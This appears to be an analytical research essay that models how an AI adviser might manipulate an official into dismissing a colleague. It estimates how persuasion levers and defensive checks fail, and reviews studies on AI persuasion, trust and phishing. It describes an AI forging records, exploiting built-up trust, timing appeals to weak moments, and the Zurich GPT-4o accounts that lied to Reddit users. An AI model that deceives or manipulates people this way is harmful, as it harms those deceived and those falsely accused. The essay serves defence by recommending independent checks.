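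An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest did not move. Suppose the official starts at 20 on a scale of belief in the colleague's disloyalty and would dismiss the colleague at 80. If everyone moves by 10, the official ends up at 30 and does not dismiss the colleague. If one person in ten moves the whole way, the adviser has roughly a 10% chance of getting the colleague dismissed.

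Whether an attempt succeeds also depends on when the attacker needs the result. Immediately after the immigration conversations, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition was about 13 percentage points higher than in a group that had watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, Chen and colleagues found, the difference was about 5 points. An attacker trying to sway a vote could rely on the larger effect only if the vote came soon after the conversations.

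Small donations are a somewhat more demanding test, because people give up something of their own. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. But the donations were fractions of a pound, as Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought. Giving away 40 pence is stronger evidence of persuasion than moving a slider, but the sum is too small to give people a reason to consult a friend first.

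Before a colleague can be dismissed, by contrast, the official has to believe the accusation and still believe it after hearing the colleague's side, the personnel office has to find the evidence adequate, and a second official has to sign. Suppose the adviser convinces the official 30% of the time, the official still believes the accusation after the colleague's denial half the time, the personnel office agrees 40% of the time, and the second official signs half the time. The overall chance of dismissal is then 3%. Even if the adviser could always convince the official firmly enough to withstand the denial, the chance would be no higher than 20%, because the personnel office and the second official can still refuse. To do better, the adviser would have to persuade them as well, with evidence that stands up to people who have different knowledge and different reasons to object.

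Convincing the official is not enough here, because it is only one stage of a longer process and the colleague can still appeal after the dismissal.

### When one moment is enough

For other decisions, a moment of belief is enough. The Arup employee deceived on a video call had to stay convinced only until the money was gone. Checking with other people didn't help, because the attacker had faked the colleagues on the call. Signing a contract, reading out a password over the phone and taking a dose of medicine are similar, because it hardly matters whether the belief lasts and nobody else has to agree.

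Suppose there is a 5% chance each day that the official feels sure enough of the colleague's guilt to sign an irrevocable order. If one signature is enough and the days are independent, the probability that the official signs within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the order takes effect only when the official confirms it the next day, the adviser must convince the official on two consecutive days, and the chance of that happening within the 30 days is about 7%. In practice, conviction tends to carry over from one day to the next, so a waiting period would protect the official less than this. It would still block orders that the official signed in a brief lapse of judgment and no longer supported the next morning.

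The premise that one success is enough is therefore true of some decisions and false of others, and institutions can change whether it holds for a given decision. For example, a bank that holds large transfers for a day, or asks for a second approval, makes a brief deception less useful to the attacker, even though its customers are as easy to deceive as before.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

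If layers matter, persuaders should do worse in ordinary life than in experiments, because an experiment removes several layers in advance. Participants have agreed to take part, are usually paid, and have set aside the time.

Chen and colleagues studied the first of McGuire's steps by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. If those 73 people responded like the participants in the survey experiment, about four of them would have changed their minds a month later.

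The researchers estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement, but their assumptions favor the chatbot. They assumed that it would work as well on the public as on paid participants. For the video, they asked 12 experts how much of its effect in the experiment would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%, because campaign advertising often has very little effect. The median answer was 14%, which would lower the video's cost to about $7 per voter. The experts were asked about advertisements that viewers cannot skip, so they expected most of the effect to disappear even among people who had the video in front of them.

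Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections had a similar experience. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that 1.7% of voters replied when one campaign texted them using a chatbot. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept the conversation going for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people contacted. Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion", partly because people who volunteer for them may not hold their beliefs very strongly. Simon likewise considers getting someone's attention harder than being persuasive.

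This evidence mostly concerns strangers. The adviser already has the official's attention, and so does an AI that the official consults every morning. In the worked example, the official received and read the forged records 63% of the time. If the official treated them as people treated the Meta advertisement, that figure would fall to 0.9%, and the adviser's chance of success would fall about seventyfold. A stranger has to overcome that disadvantage before persuasive skill matters. The failure of political chatbots is therefore good evidence that it is hard to get people's attention, but much weaker evidence that it is hard to persuade them once they are paying attention.

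Another possible explanation for the lack of visible success is that few people have made a serious attempt. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, but only a few let AI hold conversations. Linch adds that, for practical and ethical reasons, researchers may not have got the best out of the models. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and the arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. But when researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, the accounts changed people's minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile of users. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor.

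The two percentiles measure different things, since one is based on contractors' ratings of arguments and the other on whether people changed their minds. The Zurich experiment still shows that AI persuasion can work outside the laboratory on people who don't know it is happening. But the experiment took place on a forum where members post their opinions and invite others to change them, so they had already lowered the first few layers of defense.

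Another possibility is that successes go unnoticed. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations had gained a real audience and several had resorted to replying to their own posts. But such a report can only cover operations that somebody caught, and clumsy ones are the easiest to catch. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, describes a subtler method in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A person asks a chatbot about dinner, and the chatbot mentions that the dish is a certain politician's favorite. Nobody would report that as an attempt at persuasion, and the person might not remember it.

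Tadepalli answers that hidden persuasion on a large scale should still show up in election results. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. That counts against a large late swing produced by the advertisements. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because polls go wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertising. It also has no bearing on the official, because an attack that changed one person's mind about one colleague wouldn't show up in any poll.

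Linch estimates that current AI systems fall between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and getting attention. Linch gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments. If access is the main obstacle, though, the estimate could soon be out of date even if the arguments don't improve, because an AI doesn't need an advertisement to reach people who already ask it for advice every day. Chen and colleagues tested only a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

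## Whether levers and defenses fail independently

An official who comes to trust an AI may question its motives less, check its reports less carefully, and see less reason to ask anyone else. The calculations so far assumed that these checks fail independently, and that the adviser's levers do too.

Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. The official is safer than calculated if levers tend to fail together, because someone who resists the first few will probably resist the rest. Layers that tend to fail together put the official in more danger than calculated, since an attempt that gets past one check will probably get past the others.

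### When levers fail together

Suppose again that there are 50 levers, each of which works 2% of the time on average. If people are all alike and the levers are independent, about 64% of people fall for at least one. Now suppose that a tenth of people have a 20% chance of falling for any given lever, and that everyone else is immune. The average is still 2%, but only 10% of people fall for at least one, because trying more levers has no effect on the other 90%.

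The effect is this large only when people differ a lot. If half of them have a 3% chance of falling for each lever and half have a 1% chance, 59% of the whole group still fall for at least one. If half have a 4% chance and the rest are immune, about 44% do.

An adviser with a single target doesn't know whether the official is susceptible or immune, but each failed lever is evidence of immunity. In the case where a tenth of people are susceptible, the first lever has a 2% chance of working. After ten failures the official is very probably immune, and the eleventh lever has about a 0.24% chance. If the levers were independent and people were all alike, it would still have a 2% chance.

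The official would be worse off than under independence if everyone had exactly one weak spot, so that one of the 50 levers was certain to work and the other 49 never did. Each lever would still work on 2% of people, but an adviser who tried them all would always succeed. The comparison with cracking a password assumes something like this, since exactly one string of characters opens the account. At the other extreme, the same 2% of people might fall for every lever and nobody else for any, and the adviser would succeed 2% of the time. So an average success rate of 2% per lever is compatible with an overall rate anywhere between 2% and 100%.

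### When layers fail together

Five independent layers that each miss 30% of attempts together let through 0.24%. If there is also a 5% chance that the official trusts the adviser so completely that all five layers lapse, an attempt succeeds in that 5% of cases and in 0.24% of the rest. That is about 5.2% overall, roughly twenty times the rate with independent layers.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail for one shared reason. For example, one flood can stop every backup generator in the same basement. More layers of the same kind hardly help. A sixth check that misses 30% of attempts would lower the overall chance only from 5.2% to 5.1%, because an official who trusts the adviser completely will skip that check too. Halving the chance of complete trust would lower the overall chance to 2.7%.

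The adviser's chance of success also depends on whether the official's trust stays the same across attempts or varies between them. With 50 levers that each face five layers, that chance was 11%. Adding a 5% chance that the official trusts the adviser throughout raises it to 16%. If there is instead a separate 5% chance of trust on each attempt, it rises to 93%.

Some checks work the same way against every lever, which helps the official. An official may always phone the colleague or never do so, in which case that layer works against all 50 levers or none. The 11% figure instead assumed that each lever had an independent chance of getting past all five layers, as if the official decided anew each time whether to phone.

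| Layers that stand or fall once for all levers | Chance that at least one of 50 levers works |
|---|---|
| None of the five | 11% |
| One | 10% |
| Two | 6.7% |
| Three | 2.7% |
| Four | 0.8% |
| All five | 0.24% |

With four such layers, the adviser succeeds only if all four are down, which happens 0.8% of the time. In that case, someone with 50 tries will almost certainly get past the fifth layer. Having 50 levers instead of one makes the adviser about 47 times as likely to succeed when every layer acts afresh, but only about three times as likely when four layers are fixed. The case for the weakest-link view depends on the number of levers, so fixed habits of this kind weaken it more than a few extra checks would.

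The table still assumes that the layers are independent. Adding the 5% chance of complete trust to the case with four fixed layers raises the adviser's chance of success from 0.8% to 5.8%, and nearly all of that risk comes from trust.

### Whether people who fall for one lever fall for others

If some people are easy to persuade in general, those who give way to flattery should also tend to give way to fear or authority. *We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) presents a questionnaire to measure general susceptibility to persuasion, designed mainly with scams in mind. Its ten scales include social influence, the need to be consistent, self-control and attitudes to advertising. Among 500 people, the largest factor explained 27% of the variation in answers, and ten factors together explained 59%. In a second sample of 6,609 people, recruited through a BBC website,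 only five of 55 correlations exceeded 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

These results suggest a weak general tendency and many separate ones. But the data are self-reported, and some of the scales measure traits, such as self-control, that could affect many levers at once. The total score was also only loosely related to experience of real scams, with a correlation of about 0.25 with how believable people had found them.

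The same questionnaire provides a little evidence about how people respond to an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave it to students after an AI had tried to influence their answers to reasoning questions. A student who scored higher than about five in six of the others was 3.9 percentage points more likely than an average student to side with the AI. Most of that difference came from the items on whether people enjoy thinking hard. A general trait with such a small effect would leave the adviser's levers close to independent.

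Tests of cognitive biases measure what people do, so they avoid the problem of self-description. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) tested 157 French students for eight biases, including anchoring, in which people's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, and the sunk cost fallacy, in which people carry on with something hopeless because they have already invested in it. Of the 28 correlations between pairs of biases, none was higher than 0.22 and only six were statistically significant. Earlier studies that Berthet reviewed had also found no general susceptibility to bias.

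Unreliable tests make correlations look smaller than they are. If a test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The correlation of 0.22 between anchoring and hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one knew it all along, came from tests with reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.45. Correcting for this unreliability raises it to about 0.40. Several of the other tests were even less reliable and could have hidden a real connection. Berthet then improved the tests of three biases until their reliabilities were between 0.74 and 0.85, and gave them to 104 other people. The correlations were between −0.10 and 0.08, so those three biases seem to be separate.

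They are, however, only three of the 41 biases for which *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* lists tests, and not every bias is a lever. An adviser can anchor the official on a false number, but it is less obvious how the adviser could use the official's overconfidence about logic puzzles.

Phishing tests come closer to the official's situation, because real employees receive one lure after another. Many companies run these tests by sending harmless imitations of emails that try to trick readers into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company sent eight such emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The emails used different triggers, including authority, urgency and curiosity. On average, 5.67% of them drew a click.

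If the employees had all been alike and the lures independent, about 37% of them would have clicked at least once, but only 32% did. Part of the gap was due to warnings on the emails, which two thirds of the employees saw and which cut their clicks by about two thirds. Allowing for the warnings lowers the expected figure to 35%. On the same assumptions, about 1,200 people should have clicked at least twice, but 1,448 did. So some employees were more susceptible than others, but the independence formula overstated the share who clicked at least once by only a few percentage points. The error could be larger with 50 lures, since a small group of repeat victims would then account for more of the clicks.

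*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined whether similar lures catch the same people. The data covered 19,341 employees of a research university and 17 fake phishing emails sent over almost four years. The researchers noted which of five cues each email used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity, or a reference to the university's internal affairs. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not.

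Most of that difference came from lasting differences between people. After statistical adjustment for these, a click still raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 4.1 percentage points if the two emails shared no cues and by 11.1 points if their cues were identical. Each click also opened a training page, so these figures mix employees' susceptibility with the page's effects. With that reservation, they suggest that levers form related groups, and that someone who falls for one urgent request is particularly likely to fall for another.

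If the 50 levers belong to ten families of five, and the levers in each family always work or fail together, the adviser in effect has only ten levers. The chance that at least one works then falls from 64% to 18%. More ways of flattering an official who is immune to flattery, for example, would add nothing. In principle, an adviser who can tell which family suits the official should have an advantage, but experiments with personalized messages have found that tailoring adds little.

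### Differences between people and changes within one person

Apart from Hydari and colleagues' adjusted figures, all these studies compare people with one another, so they can show whether someone who resists flattery better than most also resists fear better than most. But the formula for alternative levers depends on whether the failure of flattery changes the chance that fear will work on this official. If the adviser already knows that the official has a 2% chance of giving way to each lever, the failure of flattery gives the adviser no reason to revise the chance for fear, even if other officials are at 20% or zero.

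Conversely, levers can tend to work or fail together on a given day even when a study comparing people's general susceptibility would find no differences. Suppose everyone has the same character and has a bad day one day in ten. On a bad day, any lever has a 20% chance of working on them, and on other days none does. An adviser who tried all 50 levers on one randomly chosen day would have a 10% chance of at least one working. Trying a single lever on each of 50 days would raise that chance to 64%, provided the bad days came at random.

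An adviser who works with the official every day could do better still by noticing which days are bad and saving the levers for them. Those may well be the days when the official is exhausted. If Mercier is right that tired people become more stubborn, the arithmetic is the same, but the bad days will be others, such as when the official is frightened or has just quarreled with the colleague.

To settle how levers behave within one person, researchers would have to try many of them on the same people, both close together and far apart in time. The phishing studies come closest, but they spread their emails over months or years, so they can't show what happens when someone having a bad afternoon receives several lures.

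### Trust as a shared point of failure

Trust in a source is the most plausible common cause of failure across layers of defense. For example, an official who has relied on an AI assistant for a year judged it competent long ago and does not repeat that check for every message. Comparing new claims with existing knowledge has become less useful, because much of what the official knows about the office now comes from the assistant's summaries. The assistant also supplies any counterarguments the official wants, and a friend the official consults may use the same assistant.

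Confirmations are misleading for the same reason. Suppose the official puts the chance that the colleague is disloyal at 1%, and any one report of disloyalty is three times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. Six independent reports would justify raising that chance to 88%, but six that all derive from one report would justify only about 3%. The politician whose six sources all led back to one AI could check carefully and still mistake them for independent reports.

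Jones and colleagues tested how a source's record affects what people later accept from it. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each. In the experiment most relevant to the official, the AI argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been about 95% sure of. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how often the AI talked students out of the correct answer in the fifth conversation.

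| The AI's record in the first four conversations | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

Among students who learned the right answers, a good record made the AI about three times as persuasive when it was wrong. Other students had no conversation with the AI and saw only a one-line message stating its answer, with no reasons. When the AI had a good record, 25% of them gave up the answer they had been sure of, compared with 6% when it had a bad one.

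This fits the idea of a common cause. The students knew the answer, so they had a strong check on the content of the AI's claim. The AI's record weakened that check without giving them any evidence about the question, but only partly, since a third of the students held out against an AI that had never been wrong. The students also had little to lose by changing their answer to a puzzle, whereas the official might lose a colleague. The experiment didn't measure the layers separately, so it can't show how many of them fail when trust is high.

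The results for students who never learned the right answers are more worrying for the official, because nobody tells the official the next day whether an accusation against a colleague was true. An AI that had misled these students four times running was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times (48% against 38%, a gap small enough to be chance). In another version, on questions that students were unsure about, the AI persuaded about nine in ten of them, whatever its record.

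People also seem to rely on an AI before it has a long record. In a further experiment, some people discussed the questions with an AI and others with a human who had the same instructions to persuade. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of those it disagreed with, and the humans persuaded 50%. All the participants learned the right answers as they went. By the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. The human persuaders' record made little difference, as they persuaded 51% and 45% respectively.

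Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI begins high and is lost through visible errors, rather than built through successes. A comparison that better accounts for whether the AI was arguing for a true answer suggests that a perfect record does raise the AI's success rate, from 74% to 90%. Either way, an attacker may not need to spend a year earning the official's trust, although a year without visible mistakes would help keep it.

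People also had trouble telling why an AI had misled them. Students who knew it had been wrong all four times rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). An official in that position might stop relying on the AI's figures without suspecting that it was trying to get rid of the colleague.

### How far trust carries over, and how fast it goes

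Few people who trust a doctor about medicine would take the doctor's word about a used car. Similarly, an official who relies on an AI for budget forecasts may still doubt what it says about a colleague's loyalty. If trust is specific to a subject, it can't disable the official's checks on every subject at once.

There is some evidence that people's trust in AI varies by task and field. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 people using an AI agent, trust ratings were close to 4 for advice and low-stakes work but only 3.1 for drafting emails, the task for which people most wanted to approve the agent's actions. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes a comparison of healthcare, finance and law in which the factors behind people's trust in AI varied in importance by field. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025),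 a survey of university students, also found differences between tasks, but students who trusted the chatbot with demanding or factual work tended to trust it more overall.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much trust in an AI carries over from one task to the next in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In their experiment, 240 people used what appeared to be a single AI for three tasks in varying order. By design, it was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After each of ten rounds, people saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

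About a third of the trust therefore carried over when the subject changed. Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as a departure from rational belief. That seems too strict, because a system's success at one task is some evidence that it will succeed at another. If an AI's work on budgets has raised the official's confidence in it by 30 points, the official might have about 10 extra points of confidence in its first remark about the colleague.

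An attacker may not need the official's trust to carry over from one subject to another, though. If the assistant has summarized staff reports accurately all year, the official already trusts it on staff matters, and the accusation arrives as another summary. The limits of trust give more protection when the accusation comes from a program that has only handled budgets.

The official can also withdraw trust, but only after learning of an error, and then perhaps too slowly. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have. Suppose the official trusts the AI as if they had seen it get eight answers out of ten right. Discovering one error should lower their estimate of its accuracy from 80% to 73%, but if they adjust by only half as much as they should, the estimate falls to 76%. In Jones and colleagues'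 first experiment, people who had just seen the AI get all four answers wrong still let it change their minds 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about.

Distrust can also spread. Biswas and colleagues cite research by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. This protects an official who faces several AIs working together, since catching one in a lie casts doubt on all of them. But it hurts the official if one of the others is honest and could have exposed the next lie.

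The best protection against misplaced trust is a check that happens however much the official trusts the adviser. In the example of five layers with a 5% chance of all lapsing at once, the personnel office could require the official to speak to the accused before acting. That conversation would still miss 30% of false accusations, but making this one layer compulsory lowers the adviser's chance of success from 5.2% to 1.7%, whereas a sixth optional check lowered it only to 5.1%. The conversation must not depend on the adviser, however. The rule adds very little if the official reads the adviser's briefing beforehand and relies on the adviser's summary of the colleague's answers afterwards.

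## What happens when several levers are pulled at once

An adviser in a hurry might pull several levers in a single meeting by praising the official's judgment, producing the forged records, mentioning that other people have noticed, and asking for a decision before tomorrow's vote. If five levers were independent and each had a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 9.6%.

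Levers that tend to work on the same people would add less than independent levers, but they still would not reduce the chance of success. The formula for alternative levers does not allow one lever to weaken another, so if flattery alone would carry the official past the success threshold, flattery plus forged records would too. Overlap between the people each lever works on therefore cannot explain an experiment in which an extra appeal makes a message less persuasive. Such a result means that the appeals interfere with each other. Several experiments have found this interference, although a much larger study of AI persuasion points the other way.

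### How many claims are too many

Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson asked people to imagine reading about a cereal, a restaurant, a shampoo, an ice cream shop and a politician. According to the training company Influence at Work, each of six groups saw a different number of claims, from one to six. The six-claim shampoo advertisement promised cleaner, stronger, healthier, softer, shinier and fuller hair. People who saw three claims had the best impression.

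Shu and Carlson's 2014 abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014), limits the finding to sources that people know are trying to persuade them. Impressions of other sources did not peak at three claims. Shu and Carlson propose that a fourth claim triggers persuasion knowledge, and people then doubt all the claims, including those they had accepted. Carlson added in *In Marketing Three's a Charm* (2014), an article from the Connecticut business association CBIA, that this happens only when people have some attention to spare.

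*The Charm of Three* (2016) describes another experiment, in which 365 students read between one and four claims about a cereal and were then told that the manufacturer had added one more. Adding a second or third claim improved their attitude, but adding a fourth made it worse and led them to raise more objections. Because each student rated the cereal twice, the experiment could show how one person's attitude changed, which the phishing studies mostly could not do because they compared different people. But telling students that the manufacturer had added a claim, and then asking why, probably made them think harder about its motives than a shopper would.

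In *When the "Charm of Three" Fades*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) reproduced the peak at three claims only among people who were not picturing the product. People who did picture it thought better of it when given more than three claims, apparently because they became absorbed in the scene and less skeptical. So an adviser who gets the official to imagine the colleague whispering to a rival in a restaurant may be able to add more details than one who reads out a list of charges.

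The limit can also be lower than three. Bergman, Hussein, Catapano and Tormala found in *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) that a source who gives many arguments seems more expert but also more intent on persuading, and that the two effects can cancel out. Catapano, in *15 reasons you should read this article!* (2023), describes three related experiments that measured how biased the source seemed. In one, 369 people saw a social media post with either three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine thought the writer both more knowledgeable and more biased, and they rated the coffee slightly higher but were no keener to try it. In another, 374 people read either one or ten favorable reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer, and the number made no difference to their opinion of the restaurant.

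The last experiment varied the number of reviews from one to ten among 969 people. A second review made the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased, with no net gain in persuasion. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only once about a restaurant, and Catapano infers that suspicion depends on what is normal in the setting. Jurors expect a prosecutor to argue at length, which would help explain why mock jurors in an older study found a defendant guiltier as the prosecution's arguments rose from one to four to seven. Similarly, the official may find nothing odd about nine allegations if the adviser submits them in a formal complaint, but the same allegations made over lunch would look like a campaign.

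### Weak reasons and reasons of different kinds

An extra argument can also do harm just by being weaker than the rest. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) compared real lists of ten reasons to do something with shorter lists of only the best reasons. All answers were on seven-point scales.

| Topic | People | Best reasons only | All ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to quit smoking | 34 smokers | 5.4 (two reasons) | 3.9 |
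| Intention to vote | 107 students | 6.3 (three reasons) | 5.5 |
| Whether people should consider a university | 223 online workers | 4.5 (one reason) | 4.0 |

In a fourth comparison, 54 people who wanted to be fit read either a short or a longer list of reasons to exercise. The short list worked better for those who enjoy thinking hard (5.0 against 3.7), but made no reliable difference to the others. Among people asked to design a campaign, 88% preferred the longer list in the smoking case and 83% in the university case.

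These results are tentative. The gap shrank from 1.5 points among 34 people to 0.5 among 223, which often happens when small studies exaggerate an effect, although the topics also differed. The studies also measured what people said they would do.

Weaver and colleagues explain the results by proposing that people average the strength of reasons instead of adding it up. Mentioning fresher-smelling clothes alongside the risk of a heart attack would then weaken the case against smoking rather than strengthen it slightly. But simple averaging predicts that adding any reason weaker than the best one makes a case less persuasive, and four experiments in Obermaier and Koch's *The paradox of argument strength* (2024) contradict this. In the most informative one, 123 young adults read a clinic's case for an annual health check. The strong argument alone, early detection of heart disease, produced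 an average attitude of 3.6 on a five-point scale. Adding three very weak arguments, such as the chance to escape one's daily routine, lowered it to 3.1. Adding three moderately strong ones, such as dietary advice, raised it to 4.1.

The other three experiments fit this. Very weak arguments reduced support for a new railway line (172 people) and a swimming pool renovation (118 people) by about 0.3 points each. In the experiment about a cultural center (153 people), the arguments were supposed to be weak, but readers found them fairly good, and support rose by about as much.

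Averaging can accommodate these results if people also count the opinion they held beforehand:

opinion = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here s₀ is the starting opinion, each other s is the position that one argument supports, and each w is the weight given to that position. Suppose the official's belief that the colleague is disloyal starts at 20 on a 100-point scale, and a forged record supports a position of 80. With equal weights, the official moves to 50. Adding an argument that supports 60 raises this to 53, but adding one that supports 30 instead lowers it to 43. Another argument helps only if it supports a position above the official's current one, so adding a complaint that the colleague is sometimes late could reduce the effect of the forged record.

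All these studies combined arguments of broadly the same kind, but the adviser's levers differ more than that. The closest test of combining different kinds comes from fundraising. In *Mixed reasons, missed givings*, Feiler, Tost and Grant (2012) worked with a university that emailed former students who had never donated. Some emails gave one reason to donate, either that giving makes people feel good or that it helps students and staff, and others gave both. Among the 994 people who opened an email, 6.5% of those given one reason donated, compared with 3.0% of those given both.

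If each reason had independently persuaded 6.5% of people, about 12.6% would have donated after hearing both. Even if both had persuaded exactly the same people, 6.5% would have donated. Only 46 people donated in all, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it was a drop in actual donations, not just stated intentions.

A follow-up with 159 students tested the effect of mixing selfish and altruistic reasons separately from the effect of giving more reasons. Students' average intention to give was 4.5 out of 7 whether they read one reason or two of the same kind, but 3.8 when they read one of each. In a third experiment, 88 students read an appeal for a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The mixed appeal scored 3.4, about the same as an appeal with no reasons (3.5), while either reason alone scored 4.1. Students who read the mixed appeal were more aware that someone was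 trying to influence them and felt a stronger urge to resist. Feiler and colleagues suggest that the combination looks designed for several audiences, though they did not test this. An adviser might arouse the same suspicion by telling the official that dismissing the colleague would protect the department and also advance the official's career.

### When more information persuaded more

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

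The human opponents were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and practiced beforehand. The best of them could win £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 5.6 |
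| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

As part of the second experiment, the debaters received coaching in which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be chance. The canvassers, who faced the AI in the third experiment, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

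The second experiment also tested the AI when it had to write messages of about the same length as the debaters' and at the same speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

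The fourth experiment gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new bonus and detected no remaining effect on donations. The effects on attitudes in the first three experiments also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

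The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. False claims appeared to work about as well as true ones.

This looks like the opposite of a peak at three claims, but the evidence on the number of claims is less direct than the evidence for the AI's lead. Slowing the AI also made its messages shorter and less frequent, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. By the researchers' figures, coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI with 12. The gains also diminish, since the slowed AI moved people about 10 points and roughly tripling the number of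 claims raised this only to about 14.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, people may treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular person. Only the third resembles the weakest-link argument, and their data can't separate it from the other two. If it were right, a few people should change their views a lot when the right argument comes up, while others hardly change theirs. An average shift can't show whether that happened.

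### Why the results differ

The AI made many claims but used few kinds of lever. In the policy experiments it was instructed to supply information, and in the fundraising experiment it was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Thirty-seven facts in favor of one policy are more like two altruistic reasons for giving than a mixture of altruistic and self-interested ones. However, people who had talked to the AI about the charity rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven tactics, including emotional appeals and pressure to make a commitment, and still gave more. Those ratings may only reflect a general feeling that the AI was convincing.

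The claims also differed in substance. Any manufacturer could call its product "crunchier" or "shinier", so a shopper learns more about the seller than about the product from a fourth adjective. A figure for how many households a policy would affect gives the reader new information to consider. Obermaier and Koch's results suggest that adding such points helps as long as each is reasonably strong, and an AI that knows a lot about a policy can keep finding reasonably strong points for longer than most people can.

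A conversation also lets a persuader answer objections and drop points that aren't working, whereas the smokers got a list of all ten reasons whether or not they cared about the smell of their clothes. Weaver and colleagues suggested that presenting arguments on separate pages, or with a delay between them, might lead people to add them up instead of averaging them, and the AI's claims were spread over about six exchanges. If Catapano is right about norms, 37 claims may not have seemed excessive in a fifteen-minute discussion of public policy.

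Speed may also have helped by leaving people little time to question each claim, since they received almost 300 words at once. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, which would fit Carlson's remark that skepticism takes attention. But they point out that opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as the humans' did.

For the official, the most important difference is probably whether the persuader's motive is noticeable. The participants must often have realized that their partner favored the policy, but a stranger in a paid study has no obvious private interest in British policy, whereas a shampoo company plainly wants to sell shampoo. So the official would have more reason to suspect an adviser who stood to inherit the colleague's job than one who seemed to have nothing to gain.

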